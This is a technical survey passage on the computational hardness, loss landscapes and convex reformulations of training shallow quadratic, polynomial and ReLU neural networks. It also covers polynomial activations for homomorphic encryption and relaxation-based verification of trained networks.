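With biases and a little label noise, Li and colleagues rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, not just those that use correlational queries. Their proof relies on the hardness of a cryptographic problem called continuous learning with errors. Each example pairs a Gaussian vector x with the fractional part of γwᵀx plus a little noise, where w is a secret unit vector and γ is at least 2√d. The task is to distinguish these fractional parts from random numbers. A fast method would lead to a fast quantum algorithm for estimating, to within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in d dimensions. The standard fast algorithm, published in 1982, guarantees only an exponential factor.

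In the proof, a ReLU network computes a zigzag wave of γwᵀx, which hides the same secret. Each turn of the zigzag takes one neuron. Since wᵀx is rarely much larger than √(log d), slightly more than √(d log d) neurons are enough for almost all inputs. For d = 10,000 that expression is about 300, though the theorem gives only a growth rate, without constants. All the neurons have parallel weight vectors and differ in their biases.

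If the lattice problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict even slightly better than a constant. The theorem assumes Gaussian label noise, but the noise can be smaller than any chosen power of 1/d. An earlier result let an adversary choose the noise. Li and colleagues hide the difference between that noise and Gaussian noise by adding more Gaussian noise. Without any noise, the question remains open for one hidden layer, and fragile lattice-based methods solve some similar noiseless problems. For two hidden layers, learning is hard under cryptographic assumptions even without noise.

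This hardness result also does not apply to activations of fixed degree. A polynomial of degree k in wᵀx has at most k − 1 turning points, so it cannot match a wave whose number of turning points grows with √d.

### Which conditions the guarantees need

The last column of the table gives the assumption needed to conclude that no fast algorithm exists, or that the problem lies outside NP.

| Setting | Result | Assumption |
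|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, two inputs, any data | Exact fit is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| The same with two outputs | Complete for ∃R | ∃R ≠ NP, for lying outside NP |
| One quadratic neuron, many inputs, any data | Exact fit is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Quadratic neurons with weight decay, any width | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Deep polynomial network, short rational weights, digit-reading loss | #P-hard | No collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, for lying outside NP |
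| Deep ReLU network, short rational weights | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| One hidden ReLU layer, Gaussian inputs, output weights of both signs | Cost grows like d to a power proportional to m | None, but covers only correlational queries |
| One hidden ReLU layer with biases, Gaussian inputs and noise, m above √(d log d) | No polynomial-time learner | Lattice problem is hard for quantum computers |
| Two hidden ReLU layers, Gaussian inputs, no noise | No polynomial-time learner | A related cryptographic problem is hard |

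Bartan and Pilanci's theorem is consistent with all of these, but changing any one of its conditions can make training NP-hard. With only one neuron, training includes phase retrieval as a special case. If weight decay replaces their penalty, the problem is hard at every width. If the degree rises to three, the convex problem for a wide network involves the tensor nuclear norm, which is hard to compute. Froese and Hertrich make a similar point about ReLU networks. Pilanci and Ergen's convex method trains these networks in polynomial time for fixed d, but it adds a penalty and may need as many neurons as there are examples, which is enough to fit any consistent labels exactly.

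The recovery algorithms rule out the hard teachers by assuming linearly independent or random weight vectors. Eight vectors in one plane are linearly dependent, and the lattice construction uses a single direction for all its neurons. In at least eight dimensions, moving each of the eight vectors by a small random amount makes them linearly independent and the second-order tensor non-zero. Smaller movements give a weaker signal, so a tensor method needs more examples.

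## Does gradient descent need the help?

Hardness results describe the worst case, but in practice gradient descent often trains quadratic networks successfully. This is partly because the loss has no bad local minima when the activation is a square, the output weights are fixed and there are enough neurons. The proof uses the same lifted matrix as the SDP. Bad minima can appear if training also adjusts the output weights or if the network has fewer neurons than inputs.

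### Wide networks with fixed output weights

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, studied networks with square activation and squared error, training only the hidden weights. They proved that every local minimum is global, on any dataset, if at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires m ≥ 2d. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, proved the same for m ≥ d when every output weight is 1. Their theorem allows weight decay and any convex loss with continuous second derivatives.

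To see why it holds, let T = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₘuₘᵀ. The training objective is a convex function F(T), because weight decay only adds a multiple of the trace of T. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of F at the current T. The gradient with respect to uⱼ is 2Guⱼ, so at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, Guⱼ = 0 for every neuron. There are two cases:

- If the weight vectors span the whole input space, then G = 0. Since F is convex, T is a global minimum.
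- If they do not, then with m ≥ d they are linearly dependent. Some numbers cⱼ, whose squares add up to 1, satisfy c₁u₁ + … + cₘuₘ = 0. Pick any vector z and move each uⱼ by εcⱼz. The terms proportional to ε cancel, and T becomes T + ε²zzᵀ.

In the second case the network can therefore add a small amount of any new neuron it likes. To leading order, F changes by ε²zᵀGz. If this is negative for some z, the point is a saddle and the loss can fall. If it is never negative, G is positive semidefinite, and for any other positive semidefinite matrix T′ convexity gives

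F(T′) ≥ F(T) + ⟨G, T′⟩ − ⟨G, T⟩ ≥ F(T),

because ⟨G, T⟩ is zero and ⟨G, T′⟩ is not negative. So T is again a global minimum.

For example, suppose the target is x₁² + x₂², both neurons have the weight vector (0.707, 0), and the loss is the squared difference between the matrices. The network computes x₁², the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Moving the neurons to (0.707, 0.1) and (0.707, −0.1) adds 0.02x₂² to the output and lowers the loss to 0.96.

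If the output weights include both signs, the neurons with positive weights force G to be positive semidefinite and those with negative weights force it to be negative semidefinite, so G = 0.

The argument also shows that the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to such a saddle. But the curvature may be slight, so the theorem alone does not bound the training time. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a polynomial bound in a narrower setting, with Gaussian inputs, more neurons than inputs, and a teacher whose output weights all have the same sign.

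### Fewer neurons than inputs

Du and Lee also cover networks with m < d, provided that m(m + 1)/2 exceeds the number of examples N. For 1,000 examples, 45 neurons are enough, regardless of the number of inputs. Their result requires an extra penalty u₁ᵀCu₁ + … + uₘᵀCuₘ, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix that can be arbitrarily small.

The penalty makes the weight vectors linearly dependent at every stationary point, which is enough for the second case above to apply. If they were independent, G would send m independent vectors to zero, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 independent conditions on its entries. Apart from fixed terms, G depends on only N numbers, the slopes of the loss on the N examples. With a random C added, these N numbers almost surely cannot satisfy all the conditions when m(m + 1)/2 > N.

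This proof builds on work about a method that Burer and Monteiro proposed in 2003 for large SDPs. The method stores a thin factor of the positive semidefinite matrix instead of the full matrix, and improves that factor by local search. Gradient descent on a quadratic network with output weights of 1 is this method applied to the lifted problem.

In experiments, gradient descent often succeeded with fewer neurons than Du and Lee's condition requires. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues used 20 inputs, 100 examples and teachers with square activations, and ran gradient descent from ten random starting points for each teacher. The chance that all ten runs reached a global minimum passed one half between five and six neurons, whereas Du and Lee's condition would require 14. With five or six neurons, the number of hidden weights is close to the number of examples.

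### Training the output weights too

Practitioners normally train both layers. Arjevani and colleagues prove a weaker property for this case. If the activation is the square function, m ≥ d, and the loss is a smooth convex function of T, then from any starting point there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. Gradient descent may still fail to find that path.

The smallest example has one input and one neuron, and the target is −x². The loss is (αu² + 1)². Suppose we start at α = 1 and u = 1 and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps. The network can reduce its error only by shrinking its output, so u falls to 0 while α falls to about 0.71. The gradient is then zero and the loss is 1, although α = −1 and u = 1 would give a loss of 0. The network could reach that solution without ever increasing the loss, by changing α to −1 while u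 = 0 and then increasing u, but gradient flow doesn't do this because the loss doesn't depend on α when u = 0.

Adding neurons doesn't guarantee that training finds a global minimum. For the activation zᵏ, gradient flow keeps αⱼ² − ‖uⱼ‖²/k constant for each neuron, where αⱼ is the output weight and uⱼ the vector of input weights. If this quantity starts positive, αⱼ can never change sign. Now let k be even and let the target be negative for every non-zero input. If all the output weights start positive and large enough, the network's output can never become negative, so training diverges or ends at a point that is not a global minimum. Arjevani and colleagues prove this for networks of any width that can represent every polynomial of degree k, and for any smooth convex loss with an isolated minimum at the target. The squared error is one such loss if the inputs cover the whole space. The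 bad starting points fill a region of positive volume.

They also point out that this region matters less as the network grows. If each output weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, all the output weights in a ten-neuron network start positive about once in a thousand runs. Fixing the output weights, with d positive and d negative, removes the danger entirely, so training fewer weights makes the problem easier here.

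Much less is known for degree three and above. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna prove that the downhill path exists once the network has as many neurons as the polynomial has coefficients, or 220 for a cubic activation and ten inputs. In that case, some convex losses have bad minima when there are fewer than 22 neurons. Most widths in between remain unresolved, except with two inputs, where Arjevani and colleagues show that about k/2 neurons are enough to make every point other than a global minimum escapable.

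### Gaussian inputs: a complete list

In narrow networks, bad minima are common enough to show up in ordinary training runs. Suppose a square-activation network with m < d learns from a quadratic teacher with matrix T\*, and the inputs are Gaussian. Averaged over all inputs, the squared error of a network with matrix T is

2‖T − T\*‖² + (tr(T − T\*))²,

where the first term adds up the squared differences of the entries. Without the second term, this would be the setting of the Eckart–Young theorem, which states that the best approximation of rank m keeps the m largest eigenvalues in absolute value and sets the rest to zero.

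Arjevani and colleagues extend the theorem to the Gaussian error. If T\* has full rank and distinct eigenvalues, the error has exactly "d choose m" critical points of rank m. Each keeps m of the teacher's eigenvectors and shifts each of their eigenvalues by the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by m + 2.

They tested this with five inputs, three neurons and a teacher with eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5. The best network keeps −4, 3 and 5. The discarded eigenvalues add up to −1, so each kept eigenvalue shifts by −0.2, giving −4.2, 2.8 and 4.8. A second local minimum keeps −4, −2 and 5. By the formula above, its mean squared error is 26.4, against 10.4 for the best network. It has two negative neurons and one positive, while the best network has one negative and two positive, and small changes to the weights cannot turn one into the other.

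The theory allows six candidates for a local minimum, including the solutions of lower rank. Across 1,000 runs on 50,000 examples, stochastic gradient descent ended near four of them.

The list also gives a direct way to train such a network. At a rank-m minimum, the retained eigenvalues are always the k largest and the m − k smallest for some k from 0 to m, so there are only m + 1 combinations to compare. With Gaussian inputs and plenty of data, one can fit T\* by regression, compute its eigenvalues and pick the best combination.

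### Other inputs: exponentially many critical points

This tidy picture depends on the inputs being Gaussian, or at least on their distribution looking the same in every direction or having matching fourth moments. Suppose instead that the inputs are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment μ. Let the teacher be t₁x₁² + … + t_dx_d² and let the network be a single neuron (uᵀx)². The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to uᵢ is proportional to

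uᵢ · [3‖u‖² + (μ − 3)uᵢ² − (μ − 1)tᵢ − (t₁ + … + t_d)].

At a critical point, either uᵢ or the bracket is zero for each i. Gaussian inputs have μ = 3, so the term in uᵢ² disappears. Setting the bracket to zero then fixes ‖u‖² at a value that depends on tᵢ. If the tᵢ are all different, only one entry can be non-zero, which leaves d critical points.

For any other μ, one can choose which entries of u are non-zero and solve for their squares. When the tᵢ are positive and nearly equal, these squares are all positive, so each of the d entries can be zero, positive or negative. Leaving out u = 0 and counting u and −u as one point gives (3ᵈ − 1)/2 critical points, the number in Arjevani and colleagues' theorem. With ten inputs, that is 29,524 instead of 10.

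Critical points can be harmless saddles, so the count alone doesn't show that training fails. For Laplace inputs, where μ = 6, the 512 points with no zero entries are local minima, and for this teacher they all have the same loss. Adding a small multiple of x₁x₂ to the teacher keeps all 512 minima but gives them different losses, so some become suboptimal.

When Arjevani and colleagues replaced Gaussian inputs with uniform ones and changed nothing else, the number of distinct trained networks rose from 5 to 42. Theorems that assume Gaussian inputs may therefore make training look easier than it is.

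The table collects the landscape results for the activation zᵏ.

| Degree and width | Trained weights | Loss and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, at least d output weights of each sign | Hidden | Squared error, any data | Every local minimum is global |
| k = 2, m ≥ d, output weights 1 | Hidden | Smooth convex loss with weight decay, any data | Every local minimum is global |
| k = 2, m(m + 1)/2 > N, output weights 1 | Hidden | The same plus a small random penalty | Every local minimum is global |
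| k = 2, m ≥ d | Both layers | Smooth convex loss, any data | A downhill path always exists |
| k even, any width that can represent all polynomials | Both layers | Smooth convex loss with its isolated minimum at a negative target | Bad minima or divergence from a region of positive volume |
| k = 2, m < d | Both layers | Squared error, Gaussian inputs | "d choose m" critical points of rank m |
| k = 2, m = 1 | Both layers | Squared error, some non-Gaussian inputs | (3ᵈ − 1)/2 critical points for some teachers |

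### How much data and width gradient descent needs

A network can reach a global minimum of the training loss and still predict poorly, particularly when it has more weights than training examples. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) gave an early bound showing that a network with d neurons can still generalise when the labels come from a narrower quadratic teacher network.

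Erba and colleagues recently derived exact formulas, for large networks, for the global minimum of the equivalent nuclear-norm problem. When the output weights all have the same fixed positive value and m ≥ d, the training loss has no bad minima, so these formulas also describe what gradient descent learns. At d = 300, with 60 teacher neurons, the test error of plain gradient descent closely matched the prediction.

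With d Gaussian inputs, no label noise and a teacher of d/5 neurons, their formula for vanishing weight decay gives perfect recovery from about 0.26d² examples, or roughly 2,600 when d = 100. This is far fewer than are needed to make the exact fit unique. When the teacher is very narrow, the trained network does no better than a constant guess until the number of examples reaches half the number of teacher weights.

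These results also hold for some networks with m < d. The global minimum of the convex problem usually has rank below d, and a network with at least as many neurons as that rank can represent it. Whether gradient descent finds it is a separate question. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) addresses this question by studying gradient flow with weight decay when the widths of the network and teacher are proportional to d and the number of examples is proportional to d².

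According to their analysis, training ends at a matrix that one can describe in four steps:

1. Take the teacher's matrix.
2. Add random symmetric noise, which is smaller when there are more examples and larger when the labels are noisy.
3. Subtract a constant, which depends on the weight decay, from every eigenvalue.
4. Keep the m largest positive eigenvalues and set the others to zero.

If at most m eigenvalues are positive after the third step, the limit on the width has no effect, and gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the convex problem. Stronger weight decay leaves fewer positive eigenvalues, so a narrower network is enough. When m is below the number of positive eigenvalues, the result depends on m and training converges more slowly. The squared distance to the final matrix then falls like 1/t in the training time t, compared with 1/t³ when m is above that number.

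A related analysis of training with added noise suggests that gradient flow finds the best network of a given width even below the threshold. This does not contradict the proofs that narrow quadratic networks are NP-hard to train, because those proofs use contrived datasets. It is also consistent with the bad minima in the five-input experiment, because Martin and colleagues' model fixes all output weights, including the teacher's, at positive values.

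The analysis is not a complete proof because it replaces each matrix xxᵀ with a Gaussian matrix of the same covariances and assumes that the influence of early training fades quickly enough. Its predictions still agreed very well with simulations, including some with a network of width 0.35d and a teacher of width 0.3d, most of which were below the threshold.

More data can also make predictions worse. Erba et al. and Martin et al. both find that, with noisy labels and weak weight decay, the test error peaks at the largest number of examples the network can fit exactly, then falls as more are added. Increasing the weight decay flattens the peak.

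In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analyse stochastic gradient descent for teacher networks with perpendicular weight vectors and output weights that shrink as a power law. They derive power laws for how the prediction error falls with training time, sample size and width.

### What the lift still offers

So gradient descent usually finds good weights for a wide quadratic network without help, and it avoids the large matrices that make the SDP computationally demanding. But a training run doesn't show whether its final loss is the lowest possible. One can use the SDP's dual to determine this without solving the SDP.

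Take the squared error with the penalty β(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|) and hidden weight vectors of length 1. Suppose training has reached a stationary point with predictions ŷᵢ. Set vᵢ = 2(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) and compute the eigenvalues of

v₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + v_Nx_Nx_Nᵀ.

If they all lie between −β and β, no network of any width has a lower objective. If the largest absolute value is sβ for some s > 1, dividing v by s still gives a valid lower bound. The objective is then above the optimum by at most

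(1 − 1/s)² · loss + (1 − 1/s) · penalty.

At s = 1.01, this is about 0.01% of the loss plus 1% of the penalty. The check takes one eigenvalue computation on a d-by-d matrix, and it works equally well for weight decay with output weights fixed at 1 and −1. For a cubic activation, the check needs only an upper bound on a cubic polynomial over the sphere, which an order-2 relaxation provides. So one could train a cubic network by gradient descent and use the Lasserre hierarchy only to test the result.

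The test for a global minimum is even simpler without a penalty. Arjevani and colleagues show that for a square activation and m ≥ d, a local minimum is global if the matrix T has full rank d there.

The SDP's optimal value also does not depend on a starting point. In the one-neuron example with target −x², whether gradient flow succeeds depends on the initial weights, whereas the lifted problem minimises (T + 1)² over all real T, which always gives T = −1. This advantage is largest when both layers are trained or a failed run wastes a lot of compute, and smaller when many random restarts take little compute.

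The lift has been most useful for analysing gradient descent. The proofs that wide networks have no bad minima, the list of critical points for Gaussian inputs, and the formulas for test error all represent the network as a matrix T instead of a collection of neurons. No comparable theory of gradient descent exists for degree three and above.

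## Do the guarantees reach ReLU networks and networks in use?

The fitting guarantees so far cover networks with one hidden layer of polynomial neurons, while most networks in use have many layers and activations such as ReLU. Training a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is also equivalent to solving a convex problem, but the size of that problem grows exponentially with the rank of the data.

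### One weight vector for each on-off pattern

ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so once we know which of the N examples switch a neuron on, the neuron's outputs on the data are a linear function of its weights. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) used this in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* to write an exact convex programme.

With one input and examples at x = 1 and x = −1, a positive weight switches the neuron on for the first example only, and a negative weight for the second only, so there are two on-off patterns. In general, list every pattern that some weight vector can produce and number them from 1 to P. For each pattern i the programme has two weight vectors, vᵢ for neurons with positive output weights and wᵢ for neurons with negative ones. It minimises

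loss + β(‖v₁‖ + ‖w₁‖ + … + ‖v_P‖ + ‖w_P‖).

The prediction on an example x is the sum of (vᵢ − wᵢ)ᵀx over the patterns in which x is active. This sum is linear in the unknowns vᵢ and wᵢ. Linear inequalities ensure that each vᵢ and wᵢ produces pattern i. One vector for each pattern and sign is enough, because adding the weight vectors of two neurons with the same pattern and sign gives a single neuron with the same outputs and no larger penalty.

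The penalty is equivalent to ordinary weight decay, because |α|·‖u‖ is the smallest value of (‖u‖² + α²)/2 among all weights that give the same ReLU neuron. Each non-zero vector in the solution becomes one neuron. The resulting network is globally optimal for every width at least as large as its own, and some optimal solution has at most N + 1 neurons.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the inputs span r dimensions, P is at most twice the sum of "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to r − 1. For 100 examples this gives:

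| Rank r of the data | Bound on the number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 9,902 |
| 5 | 7,852,352 |
| 10 | about 3.8 trillion |

With ten inputs and r = 10, a programme with that many patterns has about 77 trillion variables, compared with 132 in the SDP for a degree-two network on the same data.

Pilanci and Ergen point out that convolutional networks keep r small, since a 3 × 3 filter gives r = 9. For fixed r, the programme's size is polynomial in N, but the degree is r − 1. Their construction counts every image patch as an example, and for 1,000 patches the bound is already about 5 × 10¹⁹ patterns.

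### Sampling the patterns

The practical version draws random weight vectors, records the patterns they produce, and keeps only the variables for those patterns. In the terms used here this is a restriction, although Kim and Pilanci (2024) call it a relaxation in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*. Leaving out patterns shrinks the feasible set, so the result is an upper bound on the optimum, and every solution is an actual network.

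They proved that for Gaussian inputs, with N proportional to d and d large enough, the sampled problem's optimum is within a factor of C√(log 2N) of the true optimum with high probability, where C is an unspecified constant. The number of patterns must be at least proportional to the number of neurons in the optimal network, but it needs to grow only logarithmically with N.

The guarantee requires far more neurons than are needed in practice. In one case with 300 examples and ten inputs, about 30 neurons were enough to bring the objective close to its lowest observed value. The theorem's formula requires more than 100,000 to keep the chance of failure below 10%.

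A similar bound holds for gradient descent from a random start if the network is wide enough and fewer than half of the initial on-off patterns change during training. Kim and Pilanci observed that the patterns were this stable on random data and on images of handwritten digits. Both bounds require random inputs, and no approximation this simple is known for arbitrary data.

### Max-Cut inside the training problem

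Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, traced the difficulty to the dual. As for quadratic networks, a list v of N numbers gives a valid bound if the function

h(u) = v₁max(0, x₁ᵀu) + … + v_Nmax(0, x_Nᵀu)

stays between −β and β for every vector u of length 1. This is no longer an eigenvalue problem. If v is non-negative, the maximum of h is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the vectors v₁x₁, …, v_Nx_N. Each example is either in the sum or not, and choosing the best subset is a problem of the same form as Max-Cut.

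They proved that it is NP-hard to come within 0.6% of the optimal objective for classification with weight decay. Extra neurons, which make quadratic networks tractable to train, do not help here. The hard datasets give every example the same label, so classifying them is trivial and all the difficulty is in finding the smallest weights that do it.

Training is easy on some datasets. If inputs from the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs from different classes never have a positive one, the problem splits into one small convex problem per class, and two neurons are enough to reach the optimum. If only the condition on different classes holds, a random rounding like Goemans and Williamson's comes within about 25% of the optimum. For other data, the guarantee depends on a geometric ratio that can make it useless.

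### Lifting the outputs of the neurons

Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid listing patterns by splitting a neuron's input on each example into a positive part a and a negative part b. These satisfy uᵀx = a − b with a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0, so a is the ReLU output.

These conditions are quadratic, so the matrix lift applies. It stacks each neuron's positive parts, negative parts, input weights and output weights into one vector, multiplies that vector by its own transpose, and sums the results over all neurons. The sum is a matrix with 2N + d + C rows, where C is the number of outputs. The predictions, the weight decay and the conditions above are linear in the matrix's entries, and its size does not depend on the number of neurons.

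The last requirement is that the matrix must come from vectors whose a and b entries are non-negative. A matrix is called completely positive if it is a sum of terms zzᵀ in which every z has non-negative entries. Such matrices form a convex set, and with this constraint the lifted problem is exact for wide enough networks. But testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so here too convexity does not make the problem tractable.

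The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and that the entries built from a and b be non-negative. On a spiral-shaped dataset with 60 examples and two inputs, its value was 98% of the best loss that stochastic gradient descent reached with 300 neurons. With weaker weight decay, it was 77%. The global optimum lies between the relaxation's value and the loss from gradient descent, so the relaxation's value is at least 98% of the optimum in the first case and at least 77% in the second.

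Solving these SDPs took 15 to 26 minutes. For 1,000 images of digits, reduced to 20 features each, the matrix had 2,030 rows and the computation took 18 to 43 hours. Extracting weights then needs a rounding heuristic with no guarantee. On the digits, with the stronger weight decay, the rounded network scored 79%, against 82% for gradient descent and 86% for a kernel method. On a diabetes dataset, it scored 65%, against 58% for gradient descent. Prakhya and colleagues chose the classification threshold that maximised test accuracy, which inflates such scores somewhat.

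### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Another option is to train a polynomial network instead of a ReLU network. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation of ReLU is z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16, with a maximum error of 1/16. The error grows in proportion to the width of the interval, so on [−7, 7] it is about 0.44. A higher degree helps only moderately. *PRISM* (2025) reports a maximum error of 0.331 at degree four on that interval.

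The approximation error grows quickly outside the chosen interval. At z = −10, the polynomial 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47 that Bartan and Pilanci use gives 4.47, while ReLU gives 0. A certificate of optimality for a network with this polynomial activation therefore does not prove that the same weights are optimal with ReLU.

A different activation can still work well if the network trains with it from the start. Bartan and Pilanci cite results from before 2021 for deep networks with the activation z + 0.1z². These networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 96% for ReLU networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 76%, compared with 81% for ReLU networks.

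The main practical reason to accept such a loss is encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it supports only additions and multiplications, and ReLU needs a comparison. Low degrees matter because each multiplication is slow. In a test in *Kernel-Based ReLU Approximation for Homomorphic Encryption-Compatible Privacy-preserving Deep Learning Models* (2026), encrypted inference took almost 15 times as long at degree five as at degree two. *Pacifo* (2026) uses a quadratic on [−1, 1] and limits the loss of accuracy by training the encrypted network to imitate an ordinary one.

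In *AutoPoly-HE*, Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026) learn the polynomial along with the weights and try degrees from two to six. Their ResNet-18, a convolutional network, reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. They observe that convolutional networks lose more accuracy on harder tasks than transformers do, but CIFAR-100 is harder for ReLU networks too, so the drop between the two datasets does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a polynomial. Their transformers also process the image unencrypted and encrypt only the final step. The learned activations clip their inputs to a fixed range, which again requires a comparison operation.

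In *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, Li, Wu and Miao (2026) choose the quadratic by its effect on the network's decisions instead of its distance from ReLU. They take a trained network with one hidden layer, fix its weights and replace every ReLU with the same quadratic pz² + qz + s. For two classes, an example's new score is pQ + qH plus a constant, where Q is the network's output with a square activation and H is its output with no activation.

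Each example becomes a point (Q, H) in the plane. If the decision threshold is adjustable, some quadratic preserves every decision on the chosen examples if and only if a straight line separates the points of the two classes. Finding such a line is a small convex problem. In tests under encryption, the whole computation ran 1.18 to 1.68 times as fast with the quadratic as with a polynomial of degree seven. Li, Wu and Miao note that the exact guarantee covers only the examples used to choose the quadratic, and they measure performance on new inputs separately.

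### Polynomial networks with many layers

Stacking polynomial layers can make values explode. In a chain of single neurons with weights of 1, ReLU would keep an input of 6 at 6, but Bartan and Pilanci's approximation of ReLU turns it into 6.7, 7.9, 10.0, 14.5 and 26.5 after the first five layers, and about 6 × 10¹⁴ after ten. With the same approximation, an input of 4 shrinks towards 1.2.

*Sisyphus* (2021) encountered this "escaping activation" problem when training deep networks for encrypted use. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) reports that the *Sisyphus* method failed beyond 11 layers, and that its own training method controlled activations in deeper networks with high accuracy.

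Later, in *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 and the image classifier ConvNeXt with learnable polynomial activations, without clipping any values. They chose initial coefficients that keep the typical size of the signals constant from layer to layer.

In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) replace activations with products of two linear functions, which pairs of quadratic neurons can compute. Their convolutional model with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. A comparable model with ordinary activations and 27 million parameters reached 83.0% using somewhat less computation.

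Scaling factors and extra connections between layers kept training stable in networks of up to 200 layers. The models also use layer normalisation, which involves division, so they are not strictly polynomials.

So replacing ReLU need not reduce accuracy, at least on this benchmark. But these networks were trained with gradient descent, and the convex guarantees do not extend to them. Ten layers of products give a polynomial of degree 1,024, whose lifted tensor would have 1,024 indices. Exact training of deep polynomial networks can also lie outside NP.

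### Checking a trained network

When the weights are fixed, the unknown is the input, and a semidefinite lift is usually used to prove that no input in a given region produces an unwanted output. A ReLU with input a has output z = max(0, a), which holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0. Finding the network's lowest output over the region is therefore a polynomial optimization problem with a few variables per neuron, regardless of how many examples trained the network. If a relaxation's lower bound on that output is above the safety limit, the whole region is safe.

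Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that this problem also has an exact completely positive formulation. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (*(DNN)²*, 2026) study its doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires a positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries. They tested networks with random weights, two inputs and small hidden layers, such as one layer of ten neurons. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

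To save memory, they use Burer and Monteiro's method with a two-column factor. This makes the problem non-convex, and a local minimum may lie above the relaxation's optimum, so its value is not a safe bound until one proves that the minimum is global. Their search found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape, and an eigenvalue test never certified a wrong solution. However, the test currently requires solving an SDP as large as the one the factor avoids. It is not known whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

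A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a separate learned function of one variable on each connection. In *Efficient Convexification of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks with Polynomial Functional Forms*, Li, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) consider the case where these functions are polynomials. They introduce variables for the intermediate values and replace each polynomial with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it, and its concave envelope, the lowest concave function that never falls below it.

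In the random test networks, the number of inputs, hidden layers and neurons per layer, and the degree, each ranged from four to six. The bounds on the lowest output were typically within about 10% of the true value. For the widest networks, they were between one and five orders of magnitude tighter than the first bounds from three general-purpose solvers. On the deepest and widest networks, those solvers found a finite first bound in only 16% to 64% of cases. Networks with seven layers or seven neurons per layer were already too hard to solve exactly for comparison.

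*Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* comes closer to training. A neural network chooses the coefficients of a polynomial, and a sparse SDP computes a certified lower bound on that polynomial. The derivative of this bound with respect to a coefficient is the pseudo-expectation of the corresponding monomial, which the solver has already computed. Reusing these values made repeated calls up to about 2.7 times as fast as with a general method for differentiating SDPs. On larger problems, the sparse formulation needed 1.7 GiB of memory, compared with 160 GiB for a dense one.

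In a design task that required a certified lower bound, no violations occurred on unseen problems. The certificate applies to each polynomial the network produces, not to the network's weights.

### What a global optimum certifies

A certificate of global optimality for training establishes only the lowest value of a chosen objective, on given data, for a given kind of network. Suppose every training input has x₁ = x₂ and the label is x₁². If a network with square activations is trained with the penalty that makes the SDP exact, then as β tends to zero the optimum approaches a single neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)²/4. This neuron fits every example perfectly, with half the penalty of the network x₁². But at the input (1, −1) it outputs 0, while the rule behind the labels gives 1.

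The solution is already optimal, so a better optimiser would not correct this error. Training data with x₁ ≠ x₂ would correct it, and a different penalty might. A held-out test set would reveal the error only if it contained inputs with x₁ ≠ x₂.

Verification covers inputs outside the data, but only for the property one chooses to check. For example, one can prove that this network's output never exceeds 1 when x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, yet the proof does not reveal the mistake at (1, −1). Checking that the output stays within 0.1 of x₁² would reveal it, but that requires already knowing the rule.
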